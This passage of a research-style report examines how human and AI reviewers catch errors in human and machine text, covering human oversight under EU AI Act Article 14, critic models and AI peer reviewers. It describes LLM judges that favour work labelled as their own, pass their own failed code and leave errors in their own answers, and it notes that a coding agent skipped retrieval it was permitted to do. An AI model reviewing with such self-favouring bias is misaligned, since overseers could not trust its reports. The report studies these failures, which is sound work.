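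The closest tests on text use emails, and their results conflict. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment in which 33 students handled emails, some with malicious attachments. The rarer these were (20%, 5% or 1% of the emails), the harder the students found them to spot. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate this kind of result with a larger set of real emails. Wei gave different groups 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% phishing emails (messages that try to trick people into giving away private information) and found no significant difference between the groups in misses, sensitivity or criterion. Spotting a fraudulent email is also a different task from finding a wrong figure in a report, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on factual errors in prose.

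If errors are harder to catch when they are rare, reviewers could catch a different share of them in machine text than in human text for reasons unrelated to style. Rarity may also partly explain why Yamada's students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural translation, which had fewer errors than the older statistical one. An experiment can remove this effect by putting the same number of errors into the human and the machine text.

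Laboratory hit rates may also overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in routine work, where errors are usually rarer. Beck and colleagues simulated a system that was wrong so often that few people would keep using it.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Doctors missed most of the errors in a test that resembled their ordinary work. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each doctor's edits addressed them. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to address each error adequately.

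*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI models that check clinical notes, reports that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught about a quarter to a third of the false statements in drafts and about the same proportion of the important omissions. The AI models, by contrast, were much worse at noticing missing content than false content.

Trust may have contributed to the missed errors, since 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. But Biro and colleagues didn't vary trust, and the doctors may have called the drafts trustworthy because they had just read 18 of them and noticed little wrong. It is less likely that doctors missed errors because errors were extremely rare, since 22% of the drafts contained them. The hit rate is also based on only four errors, which may have been unusually hard or easy to spot.

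The experiment shows that doctors missed many errors in machine text, but no group of doctors reviewed drafts written by people. It therefore can't show whether doctors would have caught more, fewer or as many of the same four mistakes in a nurse's drafts. The BMJ's peer reviewers missed a similar share of the major errors planted in papers by human authors. The two tasks are too different for the similar figures to mean much, but the BMJ result shows that people can miss two-thirds of the errors in human-written text too.

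## What unequal detection means for human oversight

Hospitals, courts and publishers often let a machine draft or recommend something on condition that a person checks it before anyone acts on it. The hypothesis about unfamiliar writing suggests that this arrangement is fairly safe for now but may not stay so:

1. Reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in unfamiliar text.
2. Machine text is unfamiliar.
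3. Human review therefore protects better against machine errors than against human ones.
4. This protection will weaken as machine text comes to resemble human text.

### Testing the premises

Unfamiliar text doesn't reliably make errors easier to catch. Levy's readers did better on passages they already knew, although students did worst on essays they had just written. Unfamiliarity can even hide errors. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, points out that most readers spot "adn" and "hte" far more easily than the two mistakes in "Zietschrift für Wahrschleinichkeitstheorie", a misspelled German title. Readers who don't know German don't know how the words should look, so the wrong letters don't surprise them.

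Machine text isn't always unfamiliar either. Current language models write conventional prose, and people who use chatbots every day know even its quirks.

The argument also works only if "unfamiliar" means the same thing in both premises. A chatbot's report may come from an unfamiliar author and contain an unfamiliar kind of error, such as an invented book, yet be worded like an ordinary newspaper article. If only unfamiliar wording exposes errors, an unfamiliar author doesn't help. The two closest comparisons of human and machine translation have conflicting results, so they don't settle the matter.

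### Why a higher hit rate may not mean better protection

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in machine text and 50% of those in human text. The number they miss also depends on how many errors the draft contained. A machine draft with 40 errors would still have 8 after review, while a human draft with 10 would have 5.

Reviewers also have to fix the errors they notice. The students in Robert and colleagues' study fixed 53% of the errors they noticed in the machine translation, compared with 95% in the human translation. At those rates, reviewers who noticed 80% of machine errors and 50% of human errors would fix 42% of all machine errors and 48% of all human errors.

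The errors that reviewers catch may be the ones that would have done the least harm. If a report includes the claim that cabbages eat goats, readers will probably disregard the claim even if no editor removes it. They are more likely to act on a wrong but believable dose, so catching one error of that kind is worth more than catching several absurd ones.

The prediction that protection will weaken also needs care, because finished work can improve even as reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. The results from Yamada's students show that this can happen if the machine improves faster than the checking gets worse.

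Human review could also offer less protection even if machine text became no more like human text. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, judges accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model had been trained with RLHF. An organisation that sends only doubtful cases to a second reviewer would never recheck those answers.

### Correcting an error count

Unequal hit rates can also mislead people about which text is better. If reviewers find 12 errors in a machine text and 10 in a human text, the machine text looks worse, but it may contain fewer errors if reviewers caught a larger share of them. Dividing the number of errors found by the hit rate for that type of text estimates the number present.

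| | Machine text | Human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors found | 12 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Errors present | 15 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 3 | 10 |

Reviewers found 1.2 times as many errors in the machine text, but they were 1.6 times as likely to catch each error there, so the human text has more errors. The text with more detected errors has fewer errors in total whenever its detection rate is higher by a larger factor than its count.

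In Robert and colleagues' experiment, students noticed slightly fewer errors in the machine translation, although it contained more.

The correction is only as accurate as the hit rates. If researchers estimated the two rates in the table from 20 planted errors each, the 95% margins of error would be about 18 percentage points for the machine text and 22 for the human text. The estimated totals would range from about 12 to 19 for the machine text and from 14 to 36 for the human text, so nobody could tell which text had more errors. A hit rate for planted spelling mistakes is also a poor guide to how many invented facts reviewers miss.

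Needless flags, such as most of the error marks that crowd workers made on real news, must be removed from the count before the detection rate is calculated.

### Claims that machines match people

Claims of human–machine parity (that a machine's work is as good as a professional's) usually depend on human judgements of both. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached parity in translating Chinese news into English. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) re-examined this claim in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* and attributed it to weaknesses in the evaluation. The professional human translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine translations. Whether raters noticed the difference depended on who they were and how much of the text they saw.

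The original raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored sentences one at a time. Läubli and colleagues recommend using professional translators and showing them whole documents. Someone who sees a single sentence can't tell that the translation gave a company a different name two sentences earlier.

In a made-up example, a human translation has 14 errors and a machine translation has 20. In each, 12 errors are visible within a single sentence, and the rest are visible only when someone compares sentences. Raters who see isolated sentences and catch 75% of the visible errors will find 9 in each translation and rate the two as equal. They will have caught 64% of all the errors in the human translation and 45% in the machine translation. If they saw whole documents and caught 75% of all the errors, they would find 10.5 in the human translation and 15 in the machine translation.

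Läubli and colleagues also recommend using texts originally written in the source language. Some of the Chinese sentences in the 2018 test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier for a machine to translate back. Using such text changes how many errors the machine makes, so correcting for reviewers' hit rate wouldn't remove the problem.

Their results concern a 2018 system, so they don't show that current systems fall short. The subtitle of *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) refers to "the Era of Human-Level Systems". Unequal detection can also make human translators look better than they are. Only one of Li and Daems's eight students noticed that "calendar" was misspelled "calender" in the human translation.

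Even professional translators who regularly mark translation errors miss many of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had 18 such translators mark errors in news translations and then check the marked texts again. Some got their own marks back and others got a colleague's, without being told whose they were.

| | Marks deleted | Marks added | Implied hit rate of the first reading |
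| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own marks, Chinese to English | 10.9% | 30.1% | 75% |
| Own marks, English to German | 10.2% | 41.0% | 69% |
| Colleague's marks, Chinese to English | 25.3% | 59.2% | 56% |
| Colleague's marks, English to German | 20.9% | 54.6% | 59% |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the final marks are complete and correct. For instance, for every 100 original marks on their own Chinese-to-English work, translators kept or changed about 89 and added 30, so the first reading had caught about 89 of 119 errors. The true hit rates are lower if both readings missed some errors, and higher if some of the added marks were wrong.

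The translators didn't always correct false error marks. Riley and colleagues added these marks to places where three translators had found nothing wrong. On average, the translators left 13% of the marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German, and one translator left 79% unchanged.

One of the translations in each language pair was human, but Riley and colleagues pooled the results, so the results don't show whether the translators missed more errors in human or machine work. Even if reviewers caught the same share of errors in both, the errors they missed would make it easier to claim that human and machine text are equally good. If one text has 20 errors and another has 14, reviewers who catch half of them find 10 and 7. The gap shrinks from 6 to 3, which could easily look like chance in a small study.

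Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't prove parity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own comparison of human and AI annotators, which tested for a difference but not for equivalence.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed even if nobody planted any. If they find a and b errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

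N = ab / m

Suppose Ana finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, including 6 that Ana also found. Ana caught 6 of the 10 errors Ben found, so her hit rate is probably about 60%. Her 12 errors are then about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the equivalent formula for the number remaining, (a − m)(b − m)/m, where a and b are the numbers of errors each reader found and m is the number both found.

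The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate in the 1970s. It assumes that the reviewers work independently, meaning Ana is as likely to catch an error Ben missed as one he found. Klazar (2025) proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that under this assumption the estimate is usually close when a text has enough errors. The proven threshold is very conservative. If the reviewers catch 60% and 50% of the errors, the text must contain about 25,600 errors to guarantee an estimate within 20% of the truth at least 95% of the time, while a standard approximation suggests that about 65 are enough.

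With only 20 errors, the estimate is imprecise. If Ana and Ben had both found the same 5 errors, the estimated total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17. They also have to remove false alarms before making the estimate, because two each, on different passages, would raise it from 20 to 28.

### Why a shared blind spot makes the estimate too low

Reviewers who share a familiarity bias tend to catch the errors that look strange and miss the ones that look right, so their misses aren't independent. In the example below, the text has 24 errors, but Ana and Ben report the same numbers as before.

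| | Strange-looking errors | Errors that look right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Ana finds | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Ben finds | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Both find, on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The formula still estimates 20 errors in total, with 4 not yet found, but 8 actually remain. Most of the overlap comes from the strange-looking errors, which makes Ana and Ben seem more thorough than they are. If the text also contained 10 errors that neither could ever notice, their results would be the same and the estimate would still be 20.

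The estimate of total errors is too low only when the same errors are hard for both Ana and Ben to find. A shared bias doesn't lower it if the bias makes them equally likely to miss every error. For example, if each caught a random 30% of 20 errors, they would find 6 each and have 1.8 in common on average, which gives an estimate of 6 × 6 / 1.8 = 20.

The formula therefore doesn't reliably make comparisons between human and machine text fair. Reviewers might miss doubled words and typing slips in the human text because of familiarity. Training on human approval might leave the machine text with errors that most people overlook. The estimate will fall furthest below the true count for whichever text has more errors that both reviewers tend to miss.

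Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use this method to count cases of a disease from overlapping records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the method undercounts cases when a case in one source is more likely to be in the other, and that checking for this requires at least one additional source. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. But four inspectors with the same training may still miss the same defects.

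Having one person read the text repeatedly has a similar weakness. If a reader catches 75% of the remaining errors on each reading, 100 errors should fall to 0.4 after four readings. But if 75% is only an average and some errors are harder to see than others, Tierney calculates that about 1.6 remain, because the reader catches the easy errors first and is left with mostly hard ones. Tierney gives the standard deviation of the detection rates in this example as 5 percentage points, but the distribution used in the calculation has a standard deviation of about 15.

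### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing, so the article doesn't usually cover an editor who checks a chatbot's draft. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only bias the article names.

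These duties don't apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The law firm Cooley identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. That law changed the dates but not Article 14, which shows no amendments in the Commission's consolidated text.

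Article 14 doesn't set a minimum hit rate or a limit on false alarms. Knowing about automation bias may change reviewers' criterion more than their sensitivity, so that they reject more of the machine's output whether or not it is wrong. The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. The second check helps more when the two people make different mistakes. In the examples above, Ana and Ben together missed 4 of 20 errors (20%) when they worked independently and 8 of 24 (33%) when they shared a blind spot.

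### Green's objection

Green (2021), the best-known critic of such rules, examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies depend on. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system, which is a problem for a law that relies on awareness.

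People also misjudge when to overrule machines, according to Green. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Even a fairly discerning reviewer can add errors by overruling a system. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9, reverses 30 of the wrong decisions and about 48 of the correct ones. The number of errors rises from 50 to about 68. Because so few of the system's decisions are wrong, the reviewer would need a false alarm rate below about 3.2% to reduce the number of errors.

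This problem is usually smaller for people who check text. Reversing a correct yes-or-no decision makes it wrong, but an editor who doubts a correct date can look it up, leave it alone and lose only time. Many of Green's examples also involve predictions that nobody can check when making the decision, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green's evidence therefore applies less directly to reviewers who can compare the text with a source. Having something to check against still doesn't guarantee that people will catch the errors, as the doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts show.

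Green's second objection is that a human check makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody should use, and shifts the blame to the person at the end of the process. This objection would stand even if oversight worked well. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

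### The best reply

The strongest answer to Green is that people often fail as overseers but don't have to. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which human operators caught a machine's errors. They propose that oversight is effective when the overseer can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions and wants to reduce the risk.

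These conditions help explain why the same reviewer might do well with one text and badly with another. An editor who can't tell an invented book from an obscure one lacks knowledge, whatever their motivation. An editor who has read 200 clean drafts in a row may have the knowledge but no longer the attention, which Sterz and colleagues treat as part of self-control. Training could help the first editor but would probably do little for the second.

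Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts more of Green's criticism and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail. The six principles include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Laux also distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made from those who review it afterwards. For machine-generated text, an auditor could recheck a sample of documents that editors had approved to find out what the editors tend to miss.

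These replies weaken Green's claim about ability but don't answer the worry about legitimacy. Better checking can't justify a system that is unjust even when accurate, and may make such a system harder to oppose. Green concedes that how far oversight can improve is "an open empirical question".

The two sides are fairly close on practice. Green would require government agencies to show that any planned human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to get public approval for their case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm, including harm caused by the human intervention itself. Both approaches call for testing the actual system with the people who will check it, and measuring false alarms as well as missed errors. For example, a hospital that knows how well its doctors catch mistakes in a nurse's letters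 would have to measure again before relying on those doctors to check an AI's drafts.

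## Ways to find errors that do not look strange

Reviewers who check only what looks odd will miss a believable wrong date in a well-written report, whether a person or a machine wrote it. They need a reason to check passages that look fine. Organisations can change what they tell reviewers about the source, give them a fixed checking routine, test them with planted errors or train them on the mistakes a particular system makes. They can also add a machine reviewer, though machines miss some kinds of errors too.

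### Hiding the source or disclosing it

An editor can hide who or what wrote each draft by removing names, labels and file details, giving every draft the same layout, and sending human and machine drafts to reviewers with the same instructions and deadline. This prevents reviewers from checking a draft less carefully because they trust its author.

Nahar and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this, because people judged fallacies more leniently when the text was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written or had no label. Hiding the source might help reviewers catch errors in human text, but it would probably change little for machine text. Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of the label for code revisions. Neither experiment followed reviewers through months of reading a mix of human and machine drafts.

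The source is also hard to hide from people who use language models every day, because many of them recognise machine prose. Even if it could be hidden, that would not make a believable wrong date easier to doubt.

Reviewers may find more errors if they know whether a person or a machine wrote the draft, because the two make different mistakes. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 20 of which are references, and 8 of the claims are wrong. A reviewer has time to check 20 claims. If a machine wrote the draft and 4 of the errors are in the references, checking the references finds 4 errors, while checking 20 claims at random finds 1.6 on average. If a person wrote it and only 1 error is in the references, checking the references finds just 1. In a small experiment by Tang and colleagues, developers who knew that Copilot had written the code did better than those who didn't.

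A reviewer could first read the draft without knowing its source and record any corrections, then learn the source and make the checks that suit it. This takes a second pass, and none of the experiments described so far tested whether it catches more errors than a single well-informed reading.

### Checking each claim against its source

A more thorough method is to check every claim instead of only those that look suspicious, so that a believable wrong date gets as much attention as an absurd one. The reviewer splits the text into factual claims, opens the source for each one, and marks the claim as supported by, contradicted by or absent from the source.

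People still miss errors when they check a report one value at a time. Beck and colleagues' participants compared values with a table this way and caught most of the confused digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The experiment had no group that only read the report, so we can't tell how much checking each value helped.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison for machine reviewers. The researchers put 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, then ran twelve AI reviewers on them. Some of the errors misrepresented a cited paper, for instance by reversing its conclusion. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, had to retrieve the cited paper before judging a claim about it. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had much the same instructions and could also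 download papers, but according to its logs it never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar instructions but no access to the cited papers. The table gives the share of citation errors that each of these three systems caught.

| | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skepthical, retrieval required | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude Code, retrieval optional | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5, no retrieval | 18.2% | 57.8% |

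Required retrieval seems to have helped a lot in astrophysics, though Skepthical also combines models from three companies, which may explain part of its lead. Required retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models know that field's literature better. More of the citation errors in machine learning were also ones that an informed reader could reject from memory, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics).

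Skepthical still missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, mainly because it did not select the faulty claims for checking. The share of errors this method catches is roughly the share of wrong claims the reviewer selects, multiplied by the share of those the reviewer recognises as wrong. A reviewer who selects half of the wrong claims and recognises 90% of those will catch 45%.

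If reviewers select the claims that look doubtful, familiarity bias still affects which claims they check. They can avoid this by checking every claim of certain kinds, such as figures, dates and references, or by choosing claims at random. Checking every claim in a report is slow, since 200 claims at three minutes each take ten hours.

The routine also starts from what the text contains, so it won't reveal what is missing. To find omissions, reviewers have to start from a list of what the text should contain. For example, before opening a drafted reply to a patient, a doctor could write down the warnings the patient needs.

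### Planting errors in everyday work

Planted errors can also serve as a routine test. A manager slips known mistakes into some drafts in the normal queue, keeps a list of them, and records which ones reviewers catch. Reviewers know about the practice but not which drafts contain planted errors. The manager tells them what they missed and removes every planted error before the text goes out, because any left in would be published.

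The register gives a direct estimate of the hit rate, but a precise estimate takes a long time. If the true rate is 70%, the number of planted errors needed for a 95% margin of 5 percentage points is

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323

A reviewer who encounters two planted errors per working day would need about 160 days to reach that number. The manager should also count needless flags, because reviewers who hear only about their misses will learn to flag more text, whether or not it contains errors.

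It is less clear that planted errors keep people attentive. They are meant to help because people tend to miss rare targets, but a few planted errors barely change how rare errors are. If 10 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, planting 10 more errors raises the share from 1% to 2%. In Wolfe and colleagues' visual search experiment, people missed only 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time. To reach that rate, the manager would have to plant errors in 490 of the correct sentences. Wei also found no significant difference in misses between a group who saw 1% phishing emails and a group who saw 20%. Knowing that a test is under way might still help reviewers, but the experiments described so far didn't test this in ordinary editing.

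The planted errors also need to be subtle. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that a manager could copy. OpenAI paid programmers to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as though they had found it in a review. The programmers also had to check that an AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The resulting bugs were harder for people to find, and more serious on average, than a set of naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. But that set contained only bugs that somebody had already caught, so it left out the hardest ones.

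### Training reviewers on a system's errors

To train reviewers for a particular system, experts mark the errors in a sample of its output and identify which kinds reviewers tend to miss. They teach reviewers using examples of those errors and correct passages that resemble them, then test the reviewers on new texts.

General training made little difference to how many planted errors the BMJ's reviewers found. Practice with specific errors may work better, since Robert and colleagues' students did fairly well on a human translation whose planted errors resembled ones they had practised finding. But that experiment had no untrained group to compare them with, and neither study trained people on the mistakes of a particular AI system.

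An experiment with machine reviewers suggests that such training could also increase false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error and gave a short example of each. Compared with a one-sentence request for a referee report, the prompt raised the share of errors caught by 8 to 16 percentage points in astrophysics and by 12 to 38 points in machine learning, depending on the model. In astrophysics, however, the share of flags on unaltered papers that were clearly false rose from between 1% and 9% to between 17% and 27%. Describing the errors apparently made the models more likely to report them, even where there were none. People might react in the same way, so a trial of training should measure false alarms too.

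The training also goes out of date. Reviewers trained to fix the broken sentences of statistical translation systems would have been poorly prepared for the fluent mistranslations of later systems. When a system is updated, reviewers may need a new course based on a new sample of its errors.

### From critic models to automatic code review

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes models that criticised summaries. People found flaws in the summaries much more often when they could read these critiques.

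McAleese and colleagues then trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, largely on ChatGPT's code after people had inserted bugs into it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than OpenAI's contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments.

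CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments, and could delete, edit or add to them, wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. So the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments.

The contractors who rated the critiques didn't know who or what had written them. But when they rated critiques alongside their own bug descriptions, they tended to give their own descriptions higher scores than independent raters did. So people also favour their own work, as models sometimes do.

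OpenAI later replaced this research model with a reviewer inside its coding tool Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole project and run the code. The developers deliberately gave up some hits to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want a comment to appear only if

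P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose a missed bug would take the programmer 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug could take a week, a comment much less likely to be right would still be worth making.

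Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer caught a smaller share of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis about unfamiliar writing predicts for human readers, but the reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so Codex's code is the familiar kind for this reviewer. The bugs in the two kinds of code may also have differed in difficulty. The test included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that the earlier one missed.

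### Tests of AI peer reviewers

Researchers have since tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors, and the results vary greatly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 | 30% to 71% |
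| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177 | 1% to 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180 | 2% to 81% |
| Alharbi | 55 in machine learning | 145 | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify |

The first three rows give results for the worst and best systems, while the last gives an average over two models. The choice of model matters a lot. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing found almost no errors.

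When Litvak pooled the comments from all the systems, they caught 93 of the 100 errors and missed only the seven omissions mentioned earlier. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about pre-registration (a public record of the research plan) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system raised this. Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

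Zubeldia and colleagues tested for false alarms by running every system on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of flags that were false, though, so it can't be used to calculate d′. Flags about mathematics were less reliable, and among the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other AI models made most of these judgements, and a person checked the scoring of detected errors for only one paper.

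Alharbi tested whether the author's identity affects machine reviews. Each paper appeared without authors, with authors from prestigious universities, or with authors from invented, modest-sounding ones. Identity had no significant effect on the scores or the share of errors caught. Nahar and colleagues similarly found that human and AI labels barely changed models' ratings of arguments. But Alharbi's scores are weak evidence of fairness, because the models gave almost every paper about 7 out of 10, which left little room for favouritism to show. When the models read only the text, their average scores for clearly rejected and clearly accepted papers were between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ran from 3.4 to 6.8. Half of the text-only reviews also described figures that the models had never received.

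Planted errors don't measure how useful a reviewer's other comments are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. They judged 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for three AI reviewers. But they rated 60% of the criticisms by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. These percentages measure precision, not the share of a paper's flaws that each reviewer caught.

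### Models that favour familiar text

Language models also seem to favour familiar text. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models tend to prefer their own summaries, and that this preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. In the same year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that models favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own output is usually predictable to it, and so is other text in a similar style.

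Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) later found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the apparent self-preference had another cause. A model that fails a question is often also bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the votes changed. In one set of tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave equally inferior answers from other models.

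They repeated four earlier studies in this way, including Panickssery and colleagues', and attributed about 90% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. But Google's Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points in the same tests.

For a reviewer of machine text, the distinction matters less than it seems. If a model misses an error because it doesn't know the right answer, the error still goes uncaught. This is most likely to happen where the model would have made the same mistake itself.

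Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found bias even on pass-or-fail criteria that a program could check. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed work with how often it passed failed work by unrelated models. On programming tests, GPT-5's rate was about 20 times as high for its own work, though 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. A ratio that large can arise from small numbers, such as wrongly passing 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own. GPT-5's failures may also have been concentrated in problems it misunderstood, which would make them hard for it to judge, but Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty.

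A label can lead a model to favour work presented as its own, even without any familiar wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ideas that models had chosen from a shared list. None of the models had written the ideas, so their prose style couldn't affect the ratings. Without labels, the models showed no overall self-preference once the researchers had adjusted for the quality of the sets and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for more than four-fifths of their ratings. But judges scored the same set about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own selection than when it was labelled as another language model's. All ten judges showed this effect, and it didn't depend on which model had actually chosen the set. *Self-Attribution Bias*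 (2026) reports that models also rate identical code as more correct when it appears to be their own.

Models may also leave an error alone in their own output when they would correct it in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then measured how often the model reached the right result. Tsui defines the blind spot as

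1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, the blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models were able to correct their mistakes but weren't doing so. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Training one model further on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

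Models trained to reason step by step have a small blind spot, or even a negative one. The 64.5% also comes from planted errors. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as though a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Many natural errors probably reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, which attributing the errors to a user can't fill.

A model can review its work in a new session that contains only the finished text. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and 150 errors planted in code, documents and presentation scripts. The new session caught 27% of the errors, while one review in the original session caught 28% and a second review there caught 23%. When Song also took precision into account, the new session was significantly better than the second review, but not significantly better than the single review. Song had first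 reported an advantage over both, but withdrew part of the claim after excluding a run with unreliable records.

### Why more reviewers may not catch much more

Suppose two reviewers have miss rates of m₁ and m₂. If they miss errors independently, the share that both miss is m₁ × m₂. If their misses have a correlation of r, it is

m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

In the table, each of the two reviewers misses 30% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct passages. An editor accepts every flag from either reviewer. Assuming their false alarms are independent, together they wrongly flag 9.75% of the correct passages.

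| | Hit rate | d′ |
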